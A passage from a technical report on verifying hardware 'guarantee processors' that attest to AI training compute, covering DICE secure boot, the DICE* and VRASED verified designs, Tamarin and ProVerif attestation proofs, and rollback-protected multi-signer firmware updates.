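4. **Record every translator and compiler.** For HACL* this means KaRaMeL and the C compiler, with exact versions and settings. The C version of libcrux goes through three translation tools before it reaches a C compiler. bshastry, in *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2*, ran about 10 million comparisons between libcrux and other ML-KEM programs without finding a difference, but argues that the translation into C still needs such tests. They should run on the guarantee processor's own core, with the release settings, since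 Cryspen tests libcrux on only a few mainstream platforms.

5. **Check the shipped binary for timing leaks.** Cryspen offers no proof of this for libcrux and asks users who worry about side channels to contact it first. The auditor can mark the keys as secret and use an analysis tool to flag every branch, memory address and variable-time instruction in the machine code that depends on them. Measurements on the real chip should follow, because the processor's manual may be wrong about which instructions take constant time. A new compiler version or a changed optimisation setting means repeating the check, even if the source code is the same.

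## Booting approved code and deriving keys from a device secret

A guarantee processor first uses its cryptographic library at start-up, to determine which firmware to run and derive the keys that firmware will use. The industry standard for this on small chips is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from a consortium called the Trusted Computing Group. Many larger computers store measured-boot hashes in a register on a separate security chip. DICE doesn't need the extra chip because it mixes the hashes into the keys, so a device that starts different code gets different keys.

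### From power-on to an attestation key

Start-up begins in code that nobody can change after manufacture, usually because it sits in read-only memory (ROM). Only this code may read the device secret *U*, a random value of at least 256 bits. Two layers of firmware follow. L0 is small and rarely changes, while L1 would hold a guarantee processor's rules and counters. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, describe the sequence:

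1. The fixed code copies L0 from flash into the chip's working memory, hashes it and checks the signature on the hash, using a public key that the manufacturer stored on the chip. If the signature is invalid, start-up ends there.
2. The fixed code combines *U* with the hash of L0 to produce a new secret, *C*.
3. It wipes its own copies of *U* and closes a hardware latch, which blocks access to *U* until the next reset.
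4. It passes *C* to L0 and jumps to the copy in working memory. If it ran L0 from flash instead, an attacker who controlled the flash chip could swap the code after the check.
5. L0 derives an identity key pair from *C*. It also takes the hash of L1 and derives an attestation key pair from *C* and that hash.
6. L0 signs a certificate for the attestation key with its identity key, erases *C* and the private identity key, and starts L1.

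As formulas, the derivations are:

*C* = HMAC(*U*, H(L0))

identity key pair = KDF(*C*)

attestation key pair = KDF(*C*, H(L1))

HMAC is a message authentication code that uses a hash function, and KDF stands for key derivation function. Both are one-way, so L0 cannot calculate *U* from *C* and its own code, even though it has access to both. DICE documents call *U* the unique device secret (UDS), *C* the compound device identifier (CDI) and the attestation key the alias key.

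The manufacturer reads the public identity key at the factory and signs a certificate for it. L0's certificate contains the public attestation key and the hash of L1. The official who receives a statement about training compute can therefore follow the signatures from the manufacturer to the identity key, then to the attestation key, and then to the statement.

### An example with one changed byte

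Suppose a chip's owner wants it to undercount operations. He changes one byte of the L1 instruction that adds operations to the counter, so that the counter misses half of them. If L0 only measures L1 and does not check its signature, the altered firmware starts, but its hash is completely different from the original, which changes the attestation key. The table compares this with an attack on L0.

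| | Approved firmware | One byte of L1 changed | One byte of L0 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret passed to L0 | *C* | *C* | *C*′ |
| Identity key | Has the manufacturer's certificate | Unchanged | New, without a certificate |
| Attestation key | *A* | *A*′ | *A*″ |
| Hash of L1 in the certificate | Approved | Not approved | Whatever the altered L0 writes |
| Official's response | Accepts | Rejects the hash | Rejects the identity |

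The owner may still have the old certificate for *A*, which is public, and could send that instead, but he can't sign the fresh nonce in the official's request without the private half of *A*. L0 derived *A*′ this time, and deriving *A* again requires *C*, which L0 erased before starting L1.

An attack on L0 should fail earlier, at the signature check. If the owner gets past the check, the altered L0 can produce a false report about L1, but it has to sign the report with an identity key that the manufacturer has never certified. Unless the chip also keeps a version counter, the signature check would accept an old version of L0 with a valid signature, but the same mechanism exposes it.

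DICE measures code only as it loads, so if an attacker exploits a bug in the approved L1 while it is running, the hash stays the same and the attacker controls a genuine attestation key. Tao and colleagues call such a compromise unlikely when the firmware is fully verified, but their proofs do not extend beyond L0. On a guarantee processor, L1 would probably be the largest layer and the one that handles messages from outside, so I don't expect verified start-up code to reduce this risk much.

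### Keeping the identity through a firmware update

Because the identity key depends on L0, fixing a bug in L0 changes the device's identity and makes the manufacturer's certificate useless. Tao and colleagues warn that the manufacturer may have to recall devices in the field to issue them new certificates. Recalling AI chips from a rival state's data centres would be diplomatically difficult as well as expensive.

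Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide to implementing the standard, avoids this. The manufacturer certifies a key pair derived directly from *U*, so it never changes. At each start, the fixed code uses this key pair to sign a certificate for a second pair, which depends on L0, and then destroys the first private key. An update to L0 changes only the second pair. The drawback is that the fixed code must now derive signing keys and write certificates, and nobody can patch a mistake there.

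Google also mixes more than code into the secret:

*C* = KDF(*U*, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

"Authority" identifies the public keys that may approve firmware. If an owner replaces the approved key with his own, every key derived from *C* changes, even if he then signs the original firmware. "Mode" is a single byte that distinguishes normal operation from debugging and recovery, so a chip in debug mode cannot sign with its normal keys. "Hidden" is an optional value that does not appear in any certificate, such as a counter used to force a change of keys.

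A second secret is derived without the code and configuration, so it stays the same after updates. A guarantee processor could use it to encrypt records that it must still read after an update. But without a signature check at start-up, any code would receive this secret. Even with the check, an old signed version with a known flaw would receive it.

### DICE*, a verified implementation

DICE* implements both L0 and the engine, the fixed code that derives *C*. Tao and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft Research describe it as the first formally verified implementation of the two layers. They wrote it in Low* and took the hashing, key derivation and Ed25519 signatures from HACL*. The engine is 533 lines of F*, including proofs, and compiles to 205 lines of C code. L0 is 24,241 lines and compiles to 5,051.

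For both layers, F* checks memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence, as it does for HACL*. The code also allocates no memory that could still hold a secret after it finishes. The engine's contracts require the code to read *U* only while access is enabled, then disable access, and clear the stack (the memory for temporary values) last.

The proved formula differs slightly from the one in the paper's description of DICE. The code hashes *U* before using it as the HMAC key, which gives a different *C* for a secret of 32 bytes. The difference is harmless on the device itself, but a factory that used the published formula to prepare secrets and certificates in advance would issue certificates that did not match the chips' keys. Comparing a specification with its standard should catch this kind of discrepancy.

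More than two-thirds of the F* code for L0 deals with certificates in X.509, the format that websites also use. General X.509 libraries have a long record of security bugs. In DICE, if an encoding error let two different certificates produce the same bytes, an attacker might load a malicious L1 and obtain a certificate that appears to describe the approved one. F* checks that every valid certificate has exactly one encoding and that no two certificates share an encoding. The types also prevent L0 from writing secret bytes into a certificate. A small trusted function converts public keys from secret to public bytes, and if a programmer passed it a private key by mistake, the proof would fail.

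The certificate code supports only Ed25519, and its public-key field has a fixed length. A guarantee processor that also signs with ML-DSA would need new certificate code and new proofs. Google's profile accepts ML-DSA, but only in the two larger versions, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87.

Tao and colleagues tested DICE* on an STM32H753ZI, a microcontroller with an Arm core running at 480 MHz, against an unverified version written by hand:

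| Layer | Boot time, DICE* | Boot time, unverified | Size, DICE* | Size, unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 689 ms | 786 ms | 68 KB | 72 KB |
| L0 | 208 ms | 313 ms | 92 KB | 92 KB |

The verified version is faster because the unverified engine checks signatures with a slower elliptic curve and the unverified L0 uses a general X.509 library, whereas DICE* has one made for the task. Verification itself doesn't explain the difference, but the comparison shows that a builder can get the proofs without giving up speed or memory.

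Those proofs don't cover two of the most important steps, checking the signature and closing access to *U*. The verified main function derives *C*, calls a function to disable access to *U* and clears the stack, but it contains no signature check. On this board, the function that should disable access is empty because the chip has no separate mechanism for it. In the F* proof, access counts as closed when the empty function returns, but it stays open until the bootloader leaves a special secure mode. The bootloader and the other board-specific code total 853 lines of unverified C and assembly.

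### Erasing secrets between stages

Each layer must also destroy its own secret before the next one starts, since a later layer that obtained *C* could impersonate an earlier one. Under Google's profile, a layer that keeps running may not even offer later layers a service that uses its secret. DICE* uses a hand-written routine to clear the stack at the end, and its developers say that someone must check by hand that the call to this routine is the last one.

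Gordon and Weinhold (2025), in *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, set out to prove the erasure itself. They took an existing DICE bootloader, written in Rust for RISC-V processors, and added annotations for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. The property is simple. For every address *i* from the start of a stage's memory to the end of its data,

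begin ≤ *i* < end → cleared(*i*)

Ordinary Rust code clears one part of this range and a short assembly routine clears the rest. Verus confirms that the two parts meet without a gap, but not that either is actually cleared, because the proof assumes that the library functions and the 53 lines of assembly satisfy their contracts. The proof also assumes that no secret has been copied elsewhere and that each stage derives its secrets correctly. Disabling access to *U* is out of scope, and the bootloader ran in a simulator, not on a chip.

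The result is still useful to someone with a working bootloader and a limited budget. Gordon and Weinhold had no experience of verification, yet they needed only 742 lines of proof for a 1,332-line program. Much larger projects, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, needed around ten lines of proof for each line of code. Gordon and Weinhold's ratio is low partly because they tried to prove little, and they expect it to rise as they add properties.

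### VRASED and hardware rules for reading the key

DICE protects *U* by blocking all access to it after start-up. VRASED, a design for very small devices, keeps its key available but lets only one routine read it. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *VRASED*, verified both the routine and the circuit that guards the key. When a verifier sends a random challenge, the routine, which is stored in ROM, derives a one-time key from the device's key and the challenge, then uses HACL*'s HMAC-SHA256 to compute a tag over the device's memory. Because the tag reflects the memory at the time of the request, it can reveal some changes made after start-up that DICE would miss.

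The circuit watches seven signals from the processor and resets it if any rule is broken. The rule for the key is:

(PC ∉ routine) ∧ read ∧ (address ∈ key) → reset

PC, the program counter, is the address of the current instruction. If that address lies outside the routine while the processor is reading the key's memory, the device resets before the next instruction. Other rules require the processor to enter the routine at its first instruction and leave at its last, since an attacker who could jump into the middle might misuse the routine's access to the key. The device also resets if an interrupt occurs during the routine or if a peripheral tries to read the key directly.

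A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed in 0.28 seconds that the finished circuit follows all the rules. The check was this fast because the circuit is tiny, adding about 6 per cent to the logic of the MSP430, the 16-bit processor the team used. The work also exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design whose developers had assumed that interrupts switch off instantly. They switch off after a short delay, during which an attacker could get at the key.

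HACL* does not wipe the stack when it finishes, so VRASED reserves 2,332 bytes of memory that only the routine can access. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also describe an alternative, running HMAC a second time with a key of zeros. HACL*'s memory use does not depend on the key, so the second run overwrites everything the first left behind. This doubles the running time, and the device must also clear its memory at every start in case a reset interrupts the first run.

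VRASED as it stands is a poor fit for a guarantee processor for two reasons. First, the verifier shares the device's key and could forge the device's answers, so a tag would not convince a third country. However, the rule about who may read the key would work equally well for a signing key. Second, the routine takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 KB, and the processor can do nothing else during that time. At that rate, a megabyte would take over 900 million cycles, though a 32-bit processor should need fewer.

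De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state that "physical hardware attacks are out of scope". Their attacker controls all the software on the device, but cannot alter the ROM, cause hardware faults or extract the key through physical side channels. DICE* excludes similar attacks, including fault injection and attacks that use electron microscopes. These are some of the attacks that matter most for a guarantee processor whose owner may be the attacker.

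VRASED was vulnerable even to attackers it was designed to stop. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) examined the implementations of VRASED and Sancus_V, another small processor design with security proofs. They found numerous attacks and demonstrated them in a simulator that reproduces the hardware cycle by cycle. All the attacks violated properties that the designers had proved, and some exploited simple programming errors. The researchers attributed the failures to models that did not match the implementations, attacker abilities that the models left out, and mistakes in the reasoning. They patched the individual flaws but warned that more may remain.

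### What the proofs assume and how to test it

All three projects rely on boot code that nobody can alter. With true ROM, an auditor can open a few sample chips, read the contents under a microscope and compare them with the published program. On the STM32 board, the boot code is in flash memory and only a setting protects it, so the auditor should try to overwrite the code, erase it and change the setting, both from firmware and through the debug port.

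The auditor should test the lock on the device secret by trying to get past it. They can put a known secret into a sample chip, load test firmware in place of L0, and try to read the secret through the processor, peripherals and debug port, including after sleep and every kind of reset. The same reads should succeed before the lock closes, because otherwise their failure afterwards doesn't show that the lock works. The auditor should also check that the start-up code doesn't close the lock too early. Locked memory on the STM32 reads as zeros, so the code would then derive its keys from zeros, and anyone with a copy of the firmware could calculate them. Google requires a factory test that would catch this by checking that an all-zero secret does not reproduce the chip's values.

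Correct hardware is harder to establish. VRASED assumes, for example, that the program counter always points to the instruction being executed and that a reset clears every register. A team could try to prove that such assumptions hold for its own processor, and could simulate attacks like those of Bognar and colleagues after every design change. Neither method shows that the factory built the chip as designed, which again requires opening samples. They also don't cover an attacker who makes a correct chip skip a check by disturbing it at the right moment.

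No test can show that nobody has read the device secret, because copying it leaves no trace. An auditor can only examine how the secret was made and who had access to it. In one of the methods that Google allows, a facility generates the secrets, loads them into the chips and destroys its copies, so everyone has to trust that it did. In another, the chip combines a random value of its own with one from outside:

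*U* = KDF(internal value, external value)

Rival states could each contribute part of the external value. A manufacturer that had rigged the chip's random number generator then could not predict *U*, as long as one state kept its contribution secret. This would not protect against someone who reads both values out of the finished chip.

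## Checking a protocol with Tamarin or ProVerif

A chip that has started approved code and derived its attestation key still has to prove this to a verifier over a network that the chip's owner may control. Ordinary testing does not find design errors in this exchange because, as Blanchet (2022) explains in *The Security Protocol Verifier ProVerif and its Horn Clause Resolution Algorithm*, they appear only when an adversary attacks the protocol. His tool, ProVerif, and Tamarin both search for such attacks automatically, and he thinks they are probably the most widely used tools of their kind.

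### Messages as terms

Both tools use the symbolic model, also known as the Dolev-Yao model. A message in this model is a term, an expression such as senc(*m*, *k*), which stands for the message *m* encrypted with the key *k*. It has no bits and no length. The modeller states what people can do with terms by writing equations:

sdec(senc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*

verify(sign(*m*, *sk*), *m*, pk(*sk*)) = true

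The first equation is the only way to get *m* out of the ciphertext. An attacker without *k* learns nothing about *m* and cannot guess *k*, an assumption called perfect cryptography. The second equation describes checking a signature with the public key pk(*sk*). No equation recovers *sk* from pk(*sk*) or from a signature.

The attacker controls the network, so he can read or drop any message and inject any term he can build from what he has seen. He can also start and interleave any number of protocol runs. Because the tools put no limit on the number of runs, no program can give an answer for every protocol, and both tools sometimes fail to reach one.

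### A small attestation protocol in Tamarin

Suppose the official from the earlier example wants to know what firmware chip *D* is running. She sends a fresh random number *n*. The chip hashes its firmware *f* and returns the hash with a signature over *n*, the hash and its own name.

In Tamarin, the state of the world is a collection of facts, and rules rewrite it. Each rule lists the facts that it needs and the facts that it produces, and it may record an event in a log called the trace. Using a rule removes the facts that it needed, unless an exclamation mark shows that they are permanent. Fresh(*x*) supplies a random value that nobody has used before. In(*x*) is a message from the attacker's network, and Out(*x*) is a message to it. Four rules are enough for this protocol:

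| Rule | Needs | Records | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a chip | Fresh(*sk*) | Nothing | !Key(*D*, *sk*), !Pub(*D*, pk(*sk*)), Out(pk(*sk*)) |
| Ask | !Pub(*D*, *P*), Fresh(*n*) | Nothing | Waiting(*D*, *n*), Out(*n*) |
| Answer | !Key(*D*, *sk*), In(*n*), In(*f*) | Signed(*D*, *n*, hash(*f*)) | Out(hash(*f*)), Out(sign((*n*, hash(*f*), *D*), *sk*)) |
| Accept | Waiting(*D*, *n*), !Pub(*D*, *P*), In(*h*), In(*s*), where *s* is valid for (*n*, *h*, *D*) under *P* | Accepted(*D*, *n*, *h*) | Nothing |

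The firmware *f* comes from the attacker because the owner decides what to install. In the model, measured boot always works, so the chip always signs the hash of the firmware it is running. The official separately compares *h* with her list of approved hashes.

The property to prove, which Tamarin calls a lemma, is:

Accepted(*D*, *n*, *h*) at time *i* ⇒ (∃ *j* < *i*: Signed(*D*, *n*, *h*) at *j*) ∧ (no Accepted(*D*, *n*, *h*) at any other time)

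The first condition requires that the named chip signed this statement earlier. The second prevents two acceptances from relying on the same signing event. Together they ensure that each acceptance has its own signing event, which researchers call injective agreement. The chip may still sign the same *n* twice if the attacker delivers the request twice, but this does no harm because the official accepts only one of the answers.

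Tamarin assumes that the lemma is false and searches backwards for a run that violates it, as *Tamgram* (2024) explains. The search ends quickly here. To be accepted, the attacker needs a signature on (*n*, *h*, *D*) under *D*'s key. If he gets it from the Answer rule, that rule has recorded the event that the lemma requires. He can't make it himself, because he would need *sk*, which no rule sends to the network. A second acceptance is also impossible. Since *n* is fresh, only one Waiting(*D*, *n*) ever exists, and Accept uses it up.

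A typing mistake could make the Accept rule impossible to use, and the lemma would then hold because nothing is ever accepted. The examples in *Property Specification*, a chapter of the Tamarin manual, therefore include a lemma stating that at least one complete run exists. Larger models use the same elements. *PRA-TLS* (2026), for instance, models a TPM, a separate security chip, signing attestation evidence and hashes of an application's code.

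### Leaving out the random number or the name

If the designers drop *n* to save a message, the chip signs only (*h*, *D*), and Tamarin finds the replay that *n* prevented. The owner keeps a signature that the official has already accepted, installs firmware that undercounts operations, and sends the same signature at the next inspection. The trace contains two acceptances but only one signing event. The first condition of the lemma still holds, since *D* did sign that hash once. A modeller who checked only that condition would get a valid proof and miss the replay.

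If the designers remove only the name *D* from the signed message, the lemma still holds, because the official checks the signature with the public key registered for *D*, and only *D* has the matching private key. The lemma fails if she also accepts any key on the manufacturer's list of genuine chips instead of looking up the key by name. The owner can then pass *n* to another chip, *E*, which runs approved firmware and signs (*n*, *h*). The official records the answer as *D*'s, although *D* may be running anything, and the owner could use *E* to answer for every chip in a data centre.

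### The same protocol as logical clauses

A ProVerif user writes the protocol as a small program whose processes create values and exchange messages. ProVerif translates it into Horn clauses, which have the form "if all of these are true, then so is that". The predicate att(*x*) means that the attacker may know *x*. In simplified form, the clauses for the attestation example include:

att(*x*) ∧ att(*k*) ⇒ att(sign(*x*, *k*))

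att(*n*) ∧ att(*f*) ∧ signed(*D*, *n*, hash(*f*)) ⇒ att(sign((*n*, hash(*f*), *D*), *sk*))

att(*h*) ∧ att(sign((*n*, *h*, *D*), *sk*)) ⇒ accepted(*D*, *n*, *h*)

The first clause lets the attacker sign anything with a key he knows. The second describes the chip, which returns a signature to anyone who supplies *n* and *f*, and records the event. The third describes the official. ProVerif combines clauses until it finds no new ones. Combining the chip's clause with the official's shows that accepted(*D*, *n*, hash(*f*)) follows when signed(*D*, *n*, hash(*f*)) has happened. The attacker's signing clause would allow an acceptance without that event, but it needs att(*sk*), which no clause supplies. Every derivation of an acceptance therefore includes the signing event, which proves the first condition of the lemma.

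ProVerif's built-in test for the second condition is weaker than Tamarin's formula. It requires only a different signing event for each acceptance, as Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann (2026) point out in *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif*. In the version without *n*, the test would allow two honest inspections with the same hash and reject the replay, while Tamarin's formula rejects both.

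### State, false attacks and searches that never end

ProVerif can use each Horn clause any number of times. This lets it handle unlimited runs, but it can also produce attacks that could not happen. Blanchet gives the example of a device that decrypts one message under a key *k* and then stops. The attacker has encrypted copies of two other keys, each under *k*, and a secret that he can decrypt only with both. The real device would decrypt only one of the keys for him, but in the clauses it decrypts both, so the secret appears to leak. ProVerif then tries to rebuild a real attack from the derivation, fails, and reports that it cannot decide. If the user marks the device's input as "precise", ProVerif takes into account that the device receives only one message, and the proof succeeds.

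Tamarin does not produce false attacks of this kind, because its rules can consume facts. That suits a guarantee processor, whose session logs and version counters change over time. ProVerif never deletes table entries, so a modeller has to add conditions to stop an old entry from counting as current.

Checking a protocol with these tools is usually slow and sometimes takes manual work. Tamarin's search may run forever or run out of memory, and the user then has to guide the proof by hand or supply intermediate lemmas. ProVerif needs less guidance but may also never finish. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA*, Sardar (2024) reports that a simple extension to an existing model of TLS, the protocol that secures websites, ran for a month on a high-end server. He eventually wrote a new model from scratch. A simple precaution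 is to tag each encrypted or signed message with a label that shows its purpose. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (2008) notes that ProVerif's method always terminates for protocols tagged in this way.

Morio and colleagues compared the two tools by building a translator from Tamarin to ProVerif and running both on 121 Tamarin models. They treated models with XOR separately because ProVerif can only approximate that operation. On the other models, both tools reached a definite result for 238 properties and agreed on 237. They disagreed on one because the translation had lost some of the original conditions. ProVerif was faster on 316 of the 344 properties that both tools finished, and the median speed-up was 6.7 times. However, it proved only 179 of the 299 universal properties that Tamarin proved. In most of the other cases, it reached the limit of two hours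 or 96 GB of memory.

These numbers probably overstate how well Tamarin performs, because people wrote the models for it and mostly kept the ones it could finish. ProVerif also proved 13 properties on which Tamarin ran out of memory.

During the comparison, Morio and colleagues found a bug in ProVerif that could lead it to false conclusions. They then found a related bug with ProVerif's developers, who have fixed both in a development version. An auditor who relies on either tool must therefore trust that it is correct, just as they trust the compiler. Translating all 121 models took about 72 seconds, so a team that models its guarantee processor in Tamarin could also check the model in ProVerif with little extra effort, provided the translator supports the features it uses.

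### Adding a stolen key

In the model so far, *sk* cannot leave the chip because no rule outputs it. A key-reveal rule releases it. The rule requires !Key(*D*, *sk*), records Reveal(*D*) and produces Out(*sk*). In ProVerif, the single clause att(*sk*) has the same effect.

The lemma now fails. The official sends *n*, and the attacker uses the reveal rule to obtain *D*'s key. He looks up the hash of the approved firmware, signs (*n*, *h*, *D*) on his laptop and sends the result. The official accepts it, although *D* has signed nothing. Changing the messages would not help, because the attacker can now do anything that *D* can do. The modeller can only restore the lemma by adding an exception:

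Accepted(*D*, *n*, *h*) at *i* ⇒ (*D* signed this earlier, and there is no other acceptance) ∨ (∃ *r* < *i*: Reveal(*D*) at *r*)

This means that the chip signed the statement or its key was revealed. The condition *r* < *i* means that stealing the key does not undermine statements the official accepted earlier. The exception covers only *D*'s key, so the proof also shows that stealing *E*'s key does not help an attacker impersonate *D*.

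That last guarantee depends on the official looking up keys by name. Suppose she instead accepts any key on the manufacturer's list, provided the signed message contains the name *D*. This works while every key is safe, because an honest *E* signs only its own name, but a thief with *E*'s key can sign a message naming *D*. The exception would then have to read "or the key of any chip on the list was revealed", and a treaty covering a million chips would depend on the security of the least protected one.

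Auditors should read a lemma's exceptions as closely as its guarantee, because a lemma with enough exceptions is easy to prove and may be worth very little. The Tamarin Prover manual has a similar example, in which *A* sends *B* a signed message. Its lemma makes an exception for the theft of either party's key, though *B*'s key plays no part in the signature. The lemma is true, but it is weaker than the guarantee the protocol provides.

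### Why key secrecy is an input to the proof

The symbolic attacker learns a term only if a rule sends it to him or he can compute it from other terms. No rule represents probing the chip with a microscope or laser, or measuring its power draw. The modeller decides whether physical theft of a key is possible by including or omitting a key-reveal rule, and Tamarin then works out the consequences. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025), which models another attestation protocol in Tamarin, states that secrets stay hidden "unless explicitly compromised".

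The rule also leaves out how difficult or likely a theft is. A theft that takes a national laboratory a year looks the same in the model as one that takes a student an afternoon. Only people who attack real chips can provide evidence about which is realistic.

The same applies to every other trusted component in a model. Sardar modelled attestation in Intel TDX, which isolates virtual machines from the rest of a server. He first trusted only the components that Intel's white paper said users had to trust. Integrity, freshness, confidentiality and chip authentication all failed. With the trusted components he proposed instead, every property except authentication held. Intel revised the white paper after he reported the problem.

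### Bounding the attacker's chance of success

Perfect cryptography is also an assumption, and a computational proof can replace it with a more precise one. In the computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program with a limited running time. The attacker might guess correctly, so the proof has to bound its chance of success.

The standard definition of security for signatures is a game. A challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker requests signatures on messages of his choice and may study each signature before choosing the next message. He wins if he produces a valid message-signature pair that the challenger did not give him. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is negligible.

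Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025), in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, extended this idea to attestation with machine-checked proofs. SSProve is a library for such proofs in the Rocq Prover, a general proof assistant. The attacker faces either the real verifier, which checks signatures mathematically, or an ideal one, which accepts only signatures on a record of those the chip has made. A forgery is what would tell the two apart. The attacker's advantage is the difference in his behaviour:

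Adv(*A*) = |Pr[*A* answers "real" when facing the real one] − Pr[*A* answers "real" when facing the ideal one]|

The main result has the form

Adv for attestation(*A*) ≤ Adv for signatures(*A* combined with the attestation protocol)

Any attack on the attestation protocol can therefore be turned into an attack on the signature scheme with the same advantage. If no attack on the scheme has an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same limit applies to attacks on the protocol.

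Zain and colleagues also prove that the advantage is exactly zero, but only for a protocol in which the program signs a message and immediately checks its own signature. The attacker has no chance to submit a forgery, so the proof needs only the fact that honest signatures pass the check. The researchers could not prove that the real and ideal versions match for the signature check on its own, where the attacker can submit anything. SSProve would have required every valid signature to be on the record, which is false because a valid signature exists mathematically whether or not the chip has computed it.

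The inequality is the more useful result because a version of it is also proved for the stand-alone operations. It leaves the strength of the signature scheme as an assumption, which is normal for this kind of proof. But the stand-alone version also assumes that the hash function never gives two inputs the same output, which is impossible for any function that shortens its input. A realistic version would assume only that such collisions are hard to find. The model also fixes the chip's state, which suits a record made at start-up better than a counter that changes during training.

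The whole development took 2,356 lines, compared with four rules and a lemma for the symbolic example. It makes sense for most teams to start with the symbolic model, which is easier to revise while the design is still changing. The computational proof also assumes that the private key isn't stolen, because the challenger in the game never loses it.

### From the model to the code

Tamarin's proof applies to the four rules in the table, not to the firmware, which may be thousands of lines of C or Rust. The model may also leave out part of what the protocol does. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) describes a critical attack on SPDM, a device-authentication standard, that earlier proofs had missed because they treated its modes separately. Proprietary hardware is also hard to model accurately. Sardar found Intel's specifications incomplete, vague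 and outdated, so even a careful modeller's description may not match the shipped product.

One way to narrow the gap is to produce the model from the code, so that a mistake in the program should show up in the model. *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* (2020) does this for C programs and passes the model to ProVerif. A theorem then turns ProVerif's symbolic proof into a computational one, provided the cryptography meets certain conditions.

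The other way is to keep the Tamarin model and prove that the code refines it, meaning that the program can send and receive only what its role in the model allows. A lemma about every trace of the model then also holds for the program, because the program adds no traces. *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) developed such a method for implementations that must work with other people's software, and *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) extends it to large codebases. For Rust, Zain and colleagues plan to connect their proofs to code through hax. The translation gaps that Kobeissi found in hax would then matter for attestation too.

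A refinement proof would catch a forgotten debugging command that lets the chip's firmware sign any bytes a technician sends it. With this command, the owner could run altered firmware, receive *n* from the official and ask the chip to sign (*n*, approved hash, *D*). The Tamarin model has no such command, so its lemma still holds, and every signature routine in the firmware may be correct. The refinement proof would fail because the Answer rule lets the chip sign only the hash of the firmware it is running. A builder can reduce the work by giving only one small module access to the attestation key. The proof then has to show that this module follows the Answer rule and that the rest of the firmware cannot reach the key.

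## Accepting signed rule updates and refusing old ones

A guarantee processor has to accept new code because researchers will find flaws in its firmware and governments will change the rules it checks. Whoever controls the updates controls what the chip will count and report. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the chip install an update only if *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions.

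### How an old version passes the check

They illustrate joint approval with a short piece of pseudocode, Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number *k*. It works as follows:

1. Hash the firmware with SHA-256.
2. Go through the signatures. Skip any signer who is missing from the table or already counts towards the total.
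3. Check each remaining signature on the hash with the signer's public key, and count the signer if it is valid.
4. Accept the firmware as soon as the count reaches *k*. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

The second step stops one party from submitting its signature three times. But it compares names, so whoever fills in the table must make sure no key appears under two names.

Suppose five states, A to E, hold the keys and *k* is 3. A, B and C sign version 7. A researcher then discovers that a malformed message makes version 7 reset its operation counter. B, D and E sign version 8, which repairs the flaw, and the chip installs it. The owner, who kept version 7 and its signatures, submits them again. The hash is unchanged and A, B and C are still in the table, so the chip counts three valid signatures and reinstalls version 7. The owner can then reset the counter at will.

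Three states did approve version 7, so nothing was forged. But none of the four inputs contains the version that the chip is running now, so Algorithm 1 cannot detect a rollback. The algorithm is only meant to show joint approval. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection elsewhere in their report and list it among the features that a guarantee processor should have. A builder who copied only the pseudocode would leave it out.

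A signature on a bare hash also does not specify what use the signer approved. The five states might use the same keys to sign firmware that switches off the limits for testing on laboratory chips. The owner of an ordinary chip could then use those signatures to install the test firmware.

### A manifest and a counter

Both problems have the same remedy. The parties sign a manifest, a short description of the update, instead of the hash alone:

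*M* = (purpose, device class, version, H(code), next signers, next threshold)

The chip also keeps a counter that can rise but never fall, set to the version it has installed. An update then takes six steps:

1. Run Algorithm 1 on *M*, with the current signers and the threshold for the stated purpose.
2. Check that the purpose and device class fit this chip.
3. Check that the version is higher than the counter.
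4. Hash the code and compare the result with the hash in *M*.
5. Write the code and the new list of signers into a spare slot in memory, and hash the code again there.
6. Raise the counter and restart from the new slot.

The boot code must also compare the version with the counter at every start, because an owner could otherwise run old code by writing it straight into the flash memory. In the example, the counter stands at 8, so the chip refuses version 7. The owner can't relabel it as version 9, since the signatures cover the version number. If version 8 turns out to be worse than an earlier version, the signers can return to the earlier code by signing it again as version 9.

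The order of the last two steps matters if the power fails. A chip that raised its counter first could end up refusing the old code without having the new code. *Protocols for a two-tiered trusted computing base* (Moreira-Sanchez, Ryan and Garcia, 2022) addresses this in a design for routers and other network equipment, in which a small hardened processor inspired by OpenTitan guards the main one. The small processor has two slots and starts even-numbered versions from one and odd-numbered versions from the other. Raising the counter by one therefore selects both the new code and the signer's new public key, which is stored beside it.

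The purpose field allows different thresholds for different kinds of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a parameter within a permitted range. The chip must take the purpose from the signed manifest and check the range itself. If it relied on the server that delivers the update, the owner could choose the easier threshold.

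Replacing a signer needs the same rollback protection as replacing code. Suppose version 8 also removed E, whose key had been stolen, and added a sixth state, F. The manifest for version 6 lists A to E as signers, and A, B and C, who signed it, are still authorised. Without the counter, the thief could replay that manifest and make E's key valid again.

Replacing keys can also force a chip to install updates it would otherwise skip. In the design by Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, the current key signs the next one, so a device cannot skip an update in which the key changed. An AI chip that has spent two years in a warehouse might have to install several outdated versions in turn, some with known flaws. The signers could avoid this by publishing each change of signers in a separate manifest without code, but these manifests would need their own counter.

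### Where to keep the counter

The counter can be stored in fuses, in rewritable memory inside the chip, or in a separate memory chip.

| Storage | What stops the owner from lowering the counter | Secret key needed? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
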